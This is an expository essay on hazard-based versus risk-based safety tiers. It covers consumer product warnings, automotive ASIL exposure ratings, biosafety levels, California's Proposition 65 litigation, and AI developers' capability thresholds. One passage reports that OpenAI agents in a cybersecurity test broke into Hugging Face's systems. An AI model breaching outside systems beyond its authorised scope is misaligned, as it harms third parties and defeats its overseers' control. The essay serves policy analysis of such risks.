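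Exposure determines whether a product needs a warning, but the hazard largely determines how strong the warning is. Manufacturers must print DANGER on products that are corrosive, extremely flammable or highly toxic, and WARNING or CAUTION on other products that need a warning. A corrosive drain cleaner therefore carries DANGER however often its buyers have accidents with it. The law bans children's products that contain a hazardous substance, with a few exemptions, such as chemistry sets.

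For burns and fires, the second condition is usually easy to judge. It is harder to judge for slow harms such as cancer, nerve damage and birth defects. CPSC issued guidelines on these in 1992 and supplemented them in 2024. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Summary of guidelines for determining chronic toxicity* (2012) sets out the method. Assessors first decide from the strength of the evidence whether a substance is toxic. Known and probable carcinogens count as toxic, but possible ones do not. A toxic substance is hazardous only if people may come into contact with it, it can enter the body, and ordinary handling and use create a significant risk of harm.

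The way assessors estimate exposure depends on the route:

- For vapours, they can monitor the air that a representative group of people breathes, or calculate it from how fast the product gives off the chemical and what the home is like. They may use data on a similar chemical only if data on the real one are scarce.
- For things people might swallow, laboratories can imitate saliva and stomach fluids, and handle the product as roughly as a person might.
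- For skin contact, they can measure how much of the substance leaches into a thin layer of liquid, and take account of the area of skin and the length and frequency of contact.

Assessors must consider accidents as well as normal use. They then compare the exposure with an acceptable daily intake. For a carcinogen, that is the intake expected to add a one-in-a-million risk of cancer over a lifetime of normal use, including use in childhood. For substances that damage nerves or harm reproduction, assessors calculate it by dividing the highest dose with no observed effect by 100 if the data come from animals, as JECFA did for aspartame, or by 10 if they come from people. If every dose had an effect, they divide the lowest dose by 1,000 for animal data or 100 for human data.

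Suppose, with invented figures, that a solvent has no observed effect on rats' nerves at 20 mg per kg of body weight per day, and the acceptable intake is a hundredth of that, 0.2 mg per kg. Although the solvent is equally toxic in both products, a glue that exposes its users to 0.05 mg per kg needs no warning about nerve damage, but a floor stripper that exposes them to 1 mg per kg does.

For example, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) advises that young children should not regularly swallow more than 15 micrograms of lead a day from consumer products. A household product that exposes children to hazardous amounts needs a warning even if it isn't intended for them. The 15-microgram figure is based on a blood-lead level of 10 micrograms per decilitre, then the usual threshold of concern. In 2021 US health officials lowered the blood-lead level they use to identify children for follow-up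 to 3.5 micrograms per decilitre. An exposure-based rule can therefore go out of date even when exposure stays the same, because scientists revise the dose they consider a concern.

### Integrity levels in cars

Carmakers build exposure into a tier through ISO 26262, an international standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) covers the stage at which engineers decide how dangerous a malfunction would be. ISO is preparing a third edition, and a 12-week ballot on the draft of its *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026) opened on 14 October 2026.

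Engineers pair each malfunction with a driving situation and give the pair three ratings. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and reflects how often the vehicle is in that situation. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means that the driver and other people have little or no chance of avoiding the harm. Together the ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with the strictest requirements at D.

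*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the shortcut of adding the three ratings. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. An event with a lower total, or a zero for any rating, gets no level and needs only ordinary quality management.

Consider an electric motor that suddenly drives the wheels harder than the driver intended. If the car spins into oncoming traffic, people may die (S3) and the driver has almost no chance of preventing it (C3). A powerful motor might cause a spin on any main road, and a weaker one only when the road is slippery. The level then depends on exposure alone:

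| Where the failure could cause a fatal spin | How often most drivers are in that situation | Exposure | Total with S3 and C3 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any main road | Almost every trip | E4 | 10 | D |
| Wet roads only | Once a month or more | E3 | 9 | C |
| Snow or ice only | A few times a year | E2 | 8 | B |
| Only when swerving around fallen cargo on a motorway | Less than once a year | E1 | 7 | A |

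Engineers can also rate exposure by time. A situation that takes up less than 1% of driving time is E2, one that takes up 1% to 10% is E3, and anything above that is E4. For a car driven 400 hours a year, the cutoffs are 4 hours and 40 hours.

Higher levels cost more to meet. At level D, the standard's target for random hardware faults that could cause the harm is fewer than one in 100 million hours of operation. At B and C it is fewer than one in 10 million, and at A there is no numerical target. But readers can't tell from the letter how bad the harm would be. A failure that could kill people, but only on snow and ice, gets level B (3 + 2 + 3), and so does one that could cause light injuries on any road (1 + 4 + 3).

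#### Where the exposure rating comes from

*A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination* (2014) calls exposure one of the more difficult parts of the analysis to predict accurately. Engineers rate exposure to the driving situation without considering how often the part is likely to fail, because the resulting safety level (ASIL) determines how reliable they have to make it. They also ignore how many vehicles the company will sell, so the same fault gets the same level in a thousand sports cars as in ten million hatchbacks, although it would injure far more people in the hatchbacks.

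The standard includes tables of common situations with suggested ratings. The German car industry association, VDA, has compiled its own catalogue from statistics. SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2018) describes a method and gives example results for systems that control a car's motion. The final rating is still a judgement. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) notes that the standard has no truly objective rating method and relies on the skills of technical experts.

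*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how consistent those experts are. It collects 3,000 analyses from real car projects, all about unwanted drive force like that in the example above. Two safety engineers independently reviewed every case and agreed on about 90% of the ratings and descriptions. But they had trained on the same rules beforehand and were reviewing analyses that others had already completed, so two companies working from scratch might agree much less.

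Wu and colleagues also asked nine AI language models to rate the cases. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the experts across all the classes, GPT-5.5 scored 0.51 for severity but 0.21 for exposure. When asked to reason step by step, the models made the serious error of giving no safety level to 41% of the cases that the experts had rated A, B or C, compared with 15% otherwise. The models may lack the engineers' judgement, but exposure ratings may also partly follow industry conventions that a description of the scene doesn't contain.

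#### How a developer could game the rating

The easiest way to lower an exposure rating is to describe the situation more narrowly. Suppose a failure could kill people on main roads, where a car spends half its driving time. The exposure rating is E4, and the level is D. If the developer divides main-road driving into ten situations by weather, traffic and time of day, each takes up about 5% of driving time and is rated E3, so the level falls to C. With a hundred situations of 0.5% each, every rating is E2 and the level is B, although the driver is in danger for just as long. The standard forbids dividing situations so finely that the level is inappropriately lowered, but engineers still have to judge how much detail is too much.

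A developer could also choose the more convenient measure of exposure. Reversing out of a parking space takes up less than 1% of driving time, which is E2, but it happens on almost every trip, which is E4. If a fault can go unnoticed until the driver selects reverse, frequency is the better measure, and a developer who used time instead would rate exposure two levels too low.

The motive for seeking lower exposure ratings is mostly cost. In *Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (2016), engineers rated some failures at level C, mainly because cars spend so much time on city roads and highways. They warned that this would add testing costs and development time, and said developers should avoid unnecessarily high ratings. Part of their case is sound, since cars rarely reach high speeds on city streets. But they also wanted to count how rarely the events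 that trigger the failure occur, which is different from how often the car is on the road. *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination* also warns that the standard's tables may overestimate exposure. Neither paper is evidence of cheating, and some ratings probably are too high, but a company has a stronger financial reason to look for overestimates than for underestimates.

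#### When the car makes its own decisions

Exposure is harder to rate for automated cars. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, point out that engineers can take exposure figures for an ordinary car from statistics on how people drive, because the system they are analysing doesn't affect those figures. An automated car sets its own speed and distance from other vehicles, so its design affects its exposure. If its designers program it to avoid braking harder than 3 metres per second squared for comfort, it should rarely need to brake much harder than 4.

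Warg and colleagues warn that this can lead to circular reasoning. A developer could cite the car's cautious driving to justify a low exposure rating, then use the low rating to justify less rigorous checks on the software that is supposed to drive cautiously. They propose replacing the exposure classes with a budget for each class of outcome, such as deaths or severe injuries. The developer lists every type of incident and estimates how often it would lead to each outcome. For every outcome j, the total over all incident types k must stay below the budget:

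Σₖ f(j,k) < F(j)

Here f(j,k) is how often incidents of type k lead to outcome j, and F(j) is the highest acceptable frequency of that outcome, which makes it a risk threshold in the strict sense. It gives designers more freedom, because they can stay within the limit by avoiding dangerous situations or by handling them well. But somebody still has to decide how many deaths are acceptable, which the paper leaves open. The developer also has to show that a very rare event will stay rare.

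### Biosafety levels

Microbiologists have two scales that run from 1 to 4, and outsiders often confuse them. Risk groups rank organisms, and biosafety levels rank containment.

An organism's risk group depends on how serious a disease it causes and whether doctors can prevent or treat that disease. On the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) list, organisms in Risk Group 1 don't cause disease in healthy adults. Those in Risk Group 4, such as the Ebola virus, cause serious or fatal disease that doctors usually cannot prevent or treat. Despite their name, risk groups are hazard tiers, because an organism's group doesn't depend on what anyone plans to do with it.

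The biosafety level describes the laboratory. At Level 1, staff can work on an open bench. At Level 2, the laboratory restricts access, and staff use a ventilated cabinet for procedures that could put the organism into the air. Level 3 laboratories also direct air from clean areas towards contaminated ones. At Level 4, staff wear full-body suits with their own air supply or work through gloves attached to sealed cabinets.

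The current US manual is the sixth edition of *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL), published by the NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2020. It treats the organism's risk group as a starting point. Before choosing a biosafety level, a laboratory also considers the planned work, including how much of the organism staff will handle, how concentrated it is, whether the procedures create airborne droplets, and how well trained the staff are.

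Work with the same organism can therefore need different levels. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis is in Risk Group 3, but staff can work on patients' samples at Level 2 if the procedures don't create airborne droplets. Once they grow the bacterium in culture, they need Level 3. The anthrax bacterium is in Risk Group 2 on the NIH list, but work that involves large quantities or is likely to put spores into the air also needs Level 3.

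The World Health Organization (WHO) went further in the fourth edition of its *Laboratory biosafety manual* (2020). Many laboratories had been setting the biosafety level from the risk group alone, even though earlier editions had told them to assess the work. Some ended up with expensive facilities they could not afford to maintain, while poor training and human error continued to cause accidents. The new manual moves away from fixed levels. Laboratories start with core requirements, which WHO expects to be enough for most work, and add "heightened control measures" where they judge them necessary after assessing likelihood and consequences. WHO reserves maximum containment for the most dangerous work. The drawback is that two laboratories doing the same work can now choose different controls, and inspectors have no single list to check them against.

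#### What Anthropic copied

Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it described as loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. ASL-1 was for systems that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, and ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed a low level of autonomy. Each higher level required stricter protection against theft of the model and stricter conditions on its release.

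Anthropic copied the biosafety scheme's containment levels but not the assessment of planned work that laboratories carry out before choosing a level for an organism. Capability tests determined a model's ASL, so capability took the place of the risk group and led directly to a set of safeguards. WHO had revised its biosafety manual three years earlier to move away from basing containment directly on the risk group.

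The 2023 policy considered exposure in places. It compared the danger from an ASL-3 model with what people could already do with a search engine or a textbook, and it set separate safeguards for keeping a model and for releasing it. Anthropic also had a practical reason to leave out the missing step. A scientist can describe an experiment in advance, but a developer that offers a model to millions of people cannot predict everything they will do with it. That reason is weaker when only the company's own staff use the model, because the company could write down their plans much as a laboratory does. Anthropic has since revised its thresholds several times.

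### Who makes the estimate, and who checks it

In all three schemes, the first estimate of exposure comes from someone with an interest in the result. The manufacturer of a household product decides whether it needs a warning, and no official has to approve the label before the product goes on sale. The chronic hazard guidelines that help with this decision are voluntary. The commission can test products and act against mislabelled ones, but it often does so only after the products have reached shops or hurt people.

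A car developer's engineers rate exposure themselves, but someone else must review their work before the rest of the design depends on it. Warg and colleagues note that this review requires the highest degree of independence in the standard. The reviewer can still work for the same company, as long as they answer to different managers. The review makes simple mistakes easier to catch, but it may not help much if the whole company wants a lower level.

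On paper, biosafety has the strongest check before work starts. The scientist proposing an experiment assesses it, and a committee at the institution reviews the assessment. Under NIH rules, the committee must have at least five members, at least two of them from outside the institution. But those rules cover research on genetically modified organisms and synthetic genetic material at institutions that receive NIH money for it. A private laboratory that works with natural organisms may have no such committee, although federal inspectors visit laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens.

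The schemes also differ in what happens when use changes. A scientist who wants to grow an organism that the committee approved only for diagnostic tests needs a new assessment, so the level can change before the exposure does, provided the scientist tells the committee. The ISO car standard requires companies that alter a system to repeat the affected parts of the safety process, but a change in drivers' habits doesn't trigger this. If a model designed for a mild climate becomes popular in the mountains, its owners may spend far more than 1% of their driving time on snow, but the exposure rating stays at E2 unless the company chooses to reassess it.

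The law on household products can respond to a change in use even when the product stays the same, because it depends on which uses are reasonably foreseeable. People clean keyboards with cans of compressed gas, but some inhale the gas to get high. In 2024 the commission proposed banning most of these dusters as hazardous substances, after counting more than 1,000 deaths from inhaling the gas between 2012 and 2021.

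## Do hazard warnings mislead the people who read them?

US federal law requires a warning on a household product only if foreseeable handling or use could seriously harm someone. California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, starts from the hazard. A business must warn people before exposing them to any chemical on a state list, unless it can show that the exposure is very low. Californians now see these warnings on furniture, fishing rods, hotel doors and parking garages.

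### The list and the duty to warn

California's Proposition 65 list holds roughly 900 chemicals "known to the state" to cause cancer or reproductive harm. The state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) maintains it, often without judging the science itself. According to Arnold & Porter's *Federal Court Permanently Enjoins Prop 65 Cancer Warnings for DEA in Cosmetics* (2026), OEHHA must add every chemical that IARC classifies as a known human carcinogen, as well as those it classifies as probable or possible carcinogens if the evidence from animals is sufficient. OEHHA added the weedkiller glyphosate this way in 2017, although it had twice concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to present a cancer hazard in drinking water.

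Any business with ten or more employees must give a "clear and reasonable" warning before it knowingly exposes someone in California to a listed chemical. The usual wording is that the product can expose you to a chemical "known to the State of California to cause cancer". Businesses may write their own version, but using the state's wording protects them from lawsuits over whether the warning was clear enough. A business that fails to warn faces a penalty of up to $2,500 a day for each violation.

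Private citizens bring most of the lawsuits. They must give 60 days' notice and can sue if no public prosecutor takes up the case. If they win, they keep a quarter of the penalty and recover their lawyers' fees. When the state's Attorney General finds that a claim has no merit, he must tell the person who brought it, but that person can still sue. The National Law Review's *Proposition 65 in 2026* (2026) counted more than 2,600 notices that private enforcers had already sent that year.

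### The safe harbour levels

Proposition 65 accounts for exposure through its "safe harbour" levels, below which a business need not warn. For a carcinogen, OEHHA's *Proposition 65 in Plain Language* defines the level as the exposure that would cause no more than one extra case of cancer in 100,000 people exposed over a 70-year lifetime. For a chemical that harms reproduction, OEHHA takes the highest dose with no observable effect and divides it by 1,000.

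The two methods can give very different answers for the same substance. Acrylamide, which forms when starchy foods are fried, roasted or baked, is listed for both cancer and reproductive harm. Its cancer level is 0.2 micrograms a day, or about 5 milligrams over 70 years. Its reproductive level, in the California Code of Regulations' *Specific Regulatory Levels*, is 140 micrograms a day, which is 700 times higher. Someone who takes in 20 micrograms a day is well below the reproductive level but at 100 times the cancer level. If cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose, that person's added lifetime risk is 1 in 1,000.

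That figure also depends on whether tumours in rodents predict tumours in people. A safe harbour level turns a hazard into an estimate of risk, but it can't show whether the hazard exists in humans.

### Why sellers warn when the risk is small

The seller has to prove that exposure is low. If OEHHA hasn't set a safe harbour level for a chemical, the seller must also work out how potent the chemical is, which takes toxicologists and money. Someone who wants to sue only has to make a credible allegation that the product contains the chemical, and does not have to show that the amount exceeds the safe harbour level.

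Suppose, with invented figures, that a company sells a lamp that exposes users to a tenth of the safe harbour level. Printing a warning would cost $1,000 a year. Without one, the company has a 10% chance each year of a claim that would cost $50,000 to fight or settle, an expected cost of $5,000 a year. On average, it saves money by warning customers about a risk that the state considers insignificant. A competitor whose lamp exposes people to ten times the safe harbour level will print the same warning, so shoppers can't tell from the warning which lamp exposes them to more.

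A shopper learns less from a warning as more of the harmless products carry it. Suppose that 1 product in 10 poses a significant risk and that 90% of the risky products carry a warning. If only 5% of the harmless products also carry it, a product with a warning has a 67% chance of being risky. If 60% of them do, the chance falls to 14%, barely above the 10% for products overall.

State officials discourage unnecessary warnings in OEHHA's *What if there is no safe harbor level?*, but a company that prints one faces no comparable threat of penalties. Many companies have used a short-form warning with only a symbol, the word "Cancer" and a web address. New rules require the short form to name at least one chemical, and businesses have until 2028 to switch. This should at least make it harder to use the same warning on every product.

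### Coffee

Roasting coffee produces acrylamide. A small non-profit, the Council for Education and Research on Toxics, sued Starbucks and dozens of other companies for selling coffee without a warning. In March 2018, a Los Angeles judge ruled against the companies because they had failed to prove that coffee's health benefits justified a higher acrylamide limit than usual.

The ruling concerned the burden of proof, though news reports made it sound like a finding that coffee causes cancer. The law requires a warning for a listed carcinogen unless the seller shows that none is needed, so the judge did not have to decide how many cancers, if any, coffee causes.

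OEHHA responded within months by proposing an exemption for the listed carcinogens that roasting and brewing coffee produce, which took effect in October 2019. The agency relied heavily on IARC's 2016 review, which found inadequate evidence that coffee causes cancer and some evidence that coffee drinkers have lower rates of liver and womb cancer. A state appeals court upheld the exemption in 2022.

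The state exempted coffee because it had good data on people who drink it, and it trusted those data over a calculation based on one of the drink's many ingredients. It did not rely on a new measurement of how much acrylamide coffee drinkers take in. Few products have been studied as well, so most sellers could not make the same case.

After researchers discovered acrylamide in food in 2002, OEHHA considered exempting chemicals that form during cooking. It acknowledged that warnings might put people off foods they need for a balanced diet and might cause "warning fatigue", in which people stop paying attention. It did not adopt the exemption, although doing so could have prevented the dispute years later.

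### What the judges found misleading

Companies have had more success in federal court, where they argue that the state is forcing them to make misleading statements about their products. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from compelled speech, but it protects businesses less when they are selling something. A state can fairly easily require a seller to disclose information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial". To require any other statement, it must show that the requirement directly serves an important public interest and goes no further than necessary.

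#### Glyphosate

In the Ninth Circuit's *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), a federal appeals court ruled by two votes to one that California could not require a cancer warning for glyphosate. The US EPA and regulators in several other countries disagreed with IARC and considered the weedkiller unlikely to cause cancer. Over the years the state offered a series of wordings, and judges rejected all of them:

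| Wording, in substance | The judges' objection |
|---|---|
| California knows that glyphosate causes cancer | "Known" has a special legal meaning that shoppers won't guess |
| California law lists glyphosate as causing cancer | The message is essentially the same, and a web link doesn't correct it |
| IARC finds a cancer hazard, while the EPA tentatively finds none | Readers will think the evidence is evenly balanced or favours IARC |
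| California knows that glyphosate causes cancer because of IARC's finding, while the EPA considers it unlikely | The wording keeps "known" and still favours one side of the debate |
| IARC calls glyphosate a probable carcinogen, the EPA and others disagree, and your risk depends on exposure | Readers will think that science is evenly divided and that somebody has established a risk |

The majority accepted that every sentence in the later versions might be literally true, but held that a warning can still mislead through its overall message, which here was that glyphosate is unsafe.

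The objection to the last version is the most relevant to hazard-based tiers. OEHHA had added a sentence explaining that many factors affect a person's "potential risk", including the level and duration of exposure. The judges thought this made the warning worse, because it implied that someone had found a risk when IARC had found only a hazard. A toxicologist would probably consider the sentence an improvement, but even an accurate reminder that exposure matters can make readers think their own exposure is a problem.

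The majority also wrote that the purpose of Proposition 65 is to inform people about risks, not hazards. That is a fair reading, since the law exempts insignificant exposures. But California had set a safe harbour level for glyphosate, which estimated when the risk would become significant. That estimate assumed glyphosate causes cancer in people, which most regulators disputed. The ruling therefore concerns both disagreement about the hazard and the gap between hazard and risk. A warning about a carcinogen that every agency recognised would raise only the problem of the gap.

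The dissenting judge, Mary Schroeder, thought the last version of the warning consisted of five accurate sentences and that a lower court should at least have considered it first. She pointed out that every safety warning conflicts with a manufacturer's wish to sell more. She also warned that if scientific disagreement can defeat a warning, companies have a reason to pay for studies that create disagreement, as the tobacco industry did. The majority replied that nobody had manufactured the dispute over glyphosate. That may be right, but the reply gives future courts no way to recognise a manufactured dispute.

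#### Acrylamide in food

The scientific authorities were more evenly divided in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2025), in which a federal district court permanently blocked warnings about acrylamide in food. IARC, the EPA and the US National Toxicology Program all consider acrylamide a probable or likely human carcinogen. The National Cancer Institute has found no consistent evidence that the amounts people eat are associated with any type of cancer. An epidemiologist hired by the Chamber reviewed 62 studies and reached a similar conclusion. The state's experts answered that such studies can't rule out an effect, because diets vary too much and cancers take too long to develop.

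California had rewritten its warning so that sellers could repeat one agency's finding, for example that IARC considers acrylamide "probably carcinogenic to humans". The state argued that the new wording could not mislead anyone, because it was accurate and the law required it only on foods above the safe harbour level. The court held that shoppers would still conclude that eating the food raised their own risk of cancer, which scientists had not established. California had defended the warning as a way to tell people about a cancer risk, and the court said the state could not also defend it as a neutral report of IARC's finding.

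The court also found that the safe harbour level did not effectively protect sellers from lawsuits. Private enforcers had sent 686 notices about acrylamide since 2019, and companies could be sued even if they could prove that their food was below the level. The state appealed in June 2025, and Mondaq's *Your Proposition 65 2025 "Wrapped"* reported that mediation was due in February 2026.

#### Later cases

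ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Blocks Prop 65 Warning for Titanium Dioxide in Cosmetics* reported that the same court blocked cancer warnings for airborne titanium dioxide in cosmetics in August 2025. The most recent injunction, from 23 June 2026, covers diethanolamine (DEA), an ingredient of shampoos and lotions. The cosmetics industry argued that the listing rested on one study of a strain of mice unusually prone to cancer, and that a parallel study of rats had found no link to cancer. The Attorney General agreed to the injunction, and the court did not rule on the merits. The National Law Review reported that he had conceded the constitutional point, but according to Arnold & Porter he still disputes it and settled because of the outcomes of earlier cases. He can ask the court to lift the injunction if the science changes.

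Around the same time, OEHHA was proposing a safe harbour level of 6.4 micrograms a day for DEA absorbed through the skin, according to Mondaq's *Prop 65 Counsel*. That level would set how much DEA triggers a warning, but another part of the state government was agreeing not to enforce the warning on cosmetics.

The argument has spread beyond California. A federal judge in New Mexico temporarily blocked a state label for products made with PFAS, a group of very persistent chemicals, according to Law360's *Judge Finds NM PFAS Label Likely Violates First Amendment*. The US Supreme Court ruled that federal law bars people from suing Monsanto for failing to warn them about its glyphosate weedkiller Roundup, according to Law360's *High Court Sends Back $28M Roundup Verdict After Durnell*. That case concerned whether federal law overrides state claims, so it does not show that such a warning would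 mislead anyone.

One hazard warning that survived in court was about exposure. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit allowed the city of Berkeley to make shops give customers a notice that did not mention cancer but said that people who carried a phone in a pocket or bra could exceed federal guidelines for radio-frequency exposure.

### How people read hazard statements

None of these decisions relied on tests of what shoppers understand. In the glyphosate case, the Ninth Circuit quoted an earlier ruling that a court needs no survey where the possibility of deception is obvious. Research suggests that the judges correctly assumed the warnings lead shoppers to overestimate the risk, though few of the studies involved real products on a shelf.

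Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic compared toxicologists' views of chemicals with the public's in *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992). The toxicologists' answers depended heavily on dose. The public was much more likely to see a chemical as either safe or dangerous, and to assume that any exposure to a carcinogen was likely to cause cancer. Someone who thinks this way would take "this product contains a carcinogen" to mean much the same as "this product may well give you cancer".

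In 2011, IARC classified radio-frequency fields, including those from mobile phones, as "possibly carcinogenic". Its press release mentioned a study that had found a 40% higher risk of glioma, a type of brain tumour, among the heaviest users. *Do People Understand IARC's 2B Categorization of RF Fields from Cell Phones?* (Wiedemann, Boerner and Repacholi, 2014) reports an online survey of how people understood this announcement. Most participants misunderstood both how likely it was that phones cause cancer and how large the increase in risk would be, and they greatly overestimated the possible risk.

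As with processed meat, readers need the baseline rate to interpret the percentage, and gliomas are rare. Participants understood the classification better when the researchers added an explanation. This is encouraging, but a sticker on a lamp has less room for explanation than an online study, and shoppers have less reason to read it.

Professionals also disagree about the terms. For *The Distinction Between Risk and Hazard* (2014), Scheer and colleagues interviewed 53 experts from German public authorities, companies, and environmental and consumer groups, some of them in focus groups. They found that people used "risk" and "hazard" differently depending on their role, including whether they had an economic interest or saw themselves as watchdogs. The study was too small and specialised to show how common each usage is, but it suggests that better definitions alone won't solve the problem,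 since some people have reasons to prefer one word over the other.

The economists Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser are more concerned about warnings that look the same whatever the size of the risk. In *Efficient Warnings, Not "Wolf or Puppy" Warnings* (2016), they compare these to an alarm that sounds for both wolves and puppies. People who always respond avoid harmless puppies, while people who have learned to ignore the alarm get bitten by wolves. Because the same warning can cause too much fear in some readers and too little caution in others, their average level of concern could look about right even if hardly anyone had understood the risk.

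### Did the warnings change the products?

Supporters of Proposition 65 can concede much of this and still defend the law, because many companies would rather change a product than put a cancer warning on it. In 2008, for example, Frito-Lay and three other food companies settled a lawsuit by agreeing to reduce the acrylamide in their potato crisps and chips. If acrylamide at those levels does any harm, the change benefited shoppers whether or not they had read a warning.

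In 2011, California listed 4-MEI, a by-product of making some caramel colourings, and Coca-Cola and PepsiCo soon told their suppliers to reduce it. Researchers later found much less 4-MEI in Pepsi bought in California than in Pepsi bought around New York. A recipe change made everywhere could not explain that difference.

A 2024 study led by the Silent Spring Institute, which studies links between chemicals and breast cancer, used national blood and urine measurements to track chemicals that California had listed. Levels were lower after listing for most of the 11 chemicals that could be compared before and after. This is weaker evidence than the cola comparison, because a national decline cannot easily be credited to one state's law, and federal rules, retailers' policies and bad publicity were pushing some of the same chemicals out of products at the time.

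In a related study, 78% of 32 business representatives said in interviews that Proposition 65 had led their companies to reformulate products. People who agree to such an interview may not be typical, but the law's opponents describe the same effect. In the acrylamide case, the California Chamber of Commerce complained that earlier settlements forced companies to choose between alarming labels and needless reformulation. Both sides accept that companies reformulated products, but whether they needed to depends on the disputed science.

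Listing can also lead to regrettable substitution. After California listed bisphenol A, the Silent Spring researchers found that levels in people fell by about 15%, while levels of the closely related bisphenol S rose by about 20%. The state has since listed bisphenol S, and the National Law Review reported that the chemical accounted for nearly a fifth of all notices in 2025. OEHHA is now considering whether to list a broader group of bisphenols.

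Many of those notices concern till receipts printed on heat-sensitive paper. OEHHA advised shops that a warning printed on the receipt does not satisfy its rules, because the customer has to see the warning before touching the paper. It suggested a sign near the till, or switching to electronic receipts or phenol-free paper. Shoppers learn very little from such a sign, but switching to phenol-free paper removes the exposure for everyone, including cashiers who handle receipts all day.

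### Can a bad warning still be a good incentive?

A hazard warning that misleads customers can still push companies to remove the hazard, at least for a while. Companies respond to what a warning would cost them in lost sales and lawsuits, and neither cost depends on customers understanding the difference between a hazard and a risk. A misunderstanding can even strengthen the incentive, because a seller will work hard to remove a trace of a carcinogen if shoppers believe it will probably make them ill.

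That incentive leads companies to put effort into avoiding the label rather than preventing the most harm. CosmeticsDesign's *Why Prop 65 matters for cosmetics and personal care stakeholders in 2026* (2026) reported that the risk of titanium dioxide warnings had affected decisions about packaging and formulation, even though the listing covered only airborne particles small enough to breathe in. Where OEHHA has set safe harbour levels, this effort is better directed because companies know how far they need to reduce exposure. The levels would work better if meeting them reliably protected a company from being sued, which at present it doesn't.

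Over-warning also weakens companies' incentive to change over time. Once nearly every hotel and car park has a sign, no hotel loses guests by putting one up, and the cheapest response to a listing is to print the warning and change nothing. The incentive probably remains strongest for foods and cosmetics, where a cancer warning is still embarrassing and a competitor may not have one. Because the incentive depends on warnings being rare enough for people to notice, the law can't be expected to keep influencing companies if its warnings no longer inform people.

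Under the recent injunctions, a US state that relies on alarming warnings to change companies' behaviour may lose the power to require them where the science is disputed. It can still set a limit on the chemical, tax it or publish its own advice. Each of these would let officials put pressure on manufacturers without asking shoppers to interpret a hazard classification.

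## Do AI developers' tiers measure hazard or risk?

Most of the tiers in AI developers' safety policies measure hazard. The developer tests what a model can do and strengthens its safeguards if the results reach a written threshold. It usually waits until it is deciding whether those safeguards are enough to consider who will have access to the model. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine of them.

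The policies differ in how much risk assessment goes into their thresholds. OpenAI's thresholds mostly describe abilities, while Google's refer to expected harm. NVIDIA scores the likelihood of harm directly.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and the more dangerous Critical, for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High capabilities could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical ones could open new routes.

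In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for useful security flaws and ways to exploit them. A model is Critical if, with no human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. None of these conditions depends on who can use the model.

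OpenAI bases its tiers on hazard, but it considers risk both before and after assigning them. It tracks a capability only if there is a plausible route from it to severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be of a kind that nobody could cause on that scale with older tools. After assigning a tier, OpenAI estimates how likely severe harm is in the planned deployment with safeguards in place.

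Deployment also affects which duties follow from the tier. If a model is High in biology, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it outside the company. If a model is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also protect against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, before its own staff use the model on a large scale. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whatever OpenAI plans to do with it, and the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified them.

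These rules count use inside the company as exposure, which is sensible because AI agents can harm outsiders even when no customer is using them. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

#### What OpenAI compares a model with

A threshold for uplift, the extra help a model gives someone making a weapon, needs a baseline, because that help could be measured against a textbook or against last year's chatbot. OpenAI's baseline for its High threshold in biology is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A model reaches High if it gives meaningfully more help than that baseline to people with only a basic technical background who want to make a known biological or chemical weapon.

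Measuring from a fixed date keeps the baseline from rising with each release. Suppose each of ten successive models made an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the model before it. Each step might look minor, but with the tenth model, success would be about 2.6 times as likely as at the start.

OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds have no such baseline. The phrase "existing bottlenecks" implies a comparison with what attackers can already do, but OpenAI gives no date for that comparison. As more attackers use AI tools, it will be harder to tell which bottlenecks still exist and whether a new model is the one removing them.

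This wording may soon change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework. But OpenAI still used the cybersecurity thresholds from April 2025 when it classified GPT-6 Astra in September.

### Google's "additional expected harm"

The main tiers in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, are "Critical Capability Levels". A model reaches the cybersecurity level if it gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A footnote defines the baseline for this and the other misuse levels as a world without generative AI.

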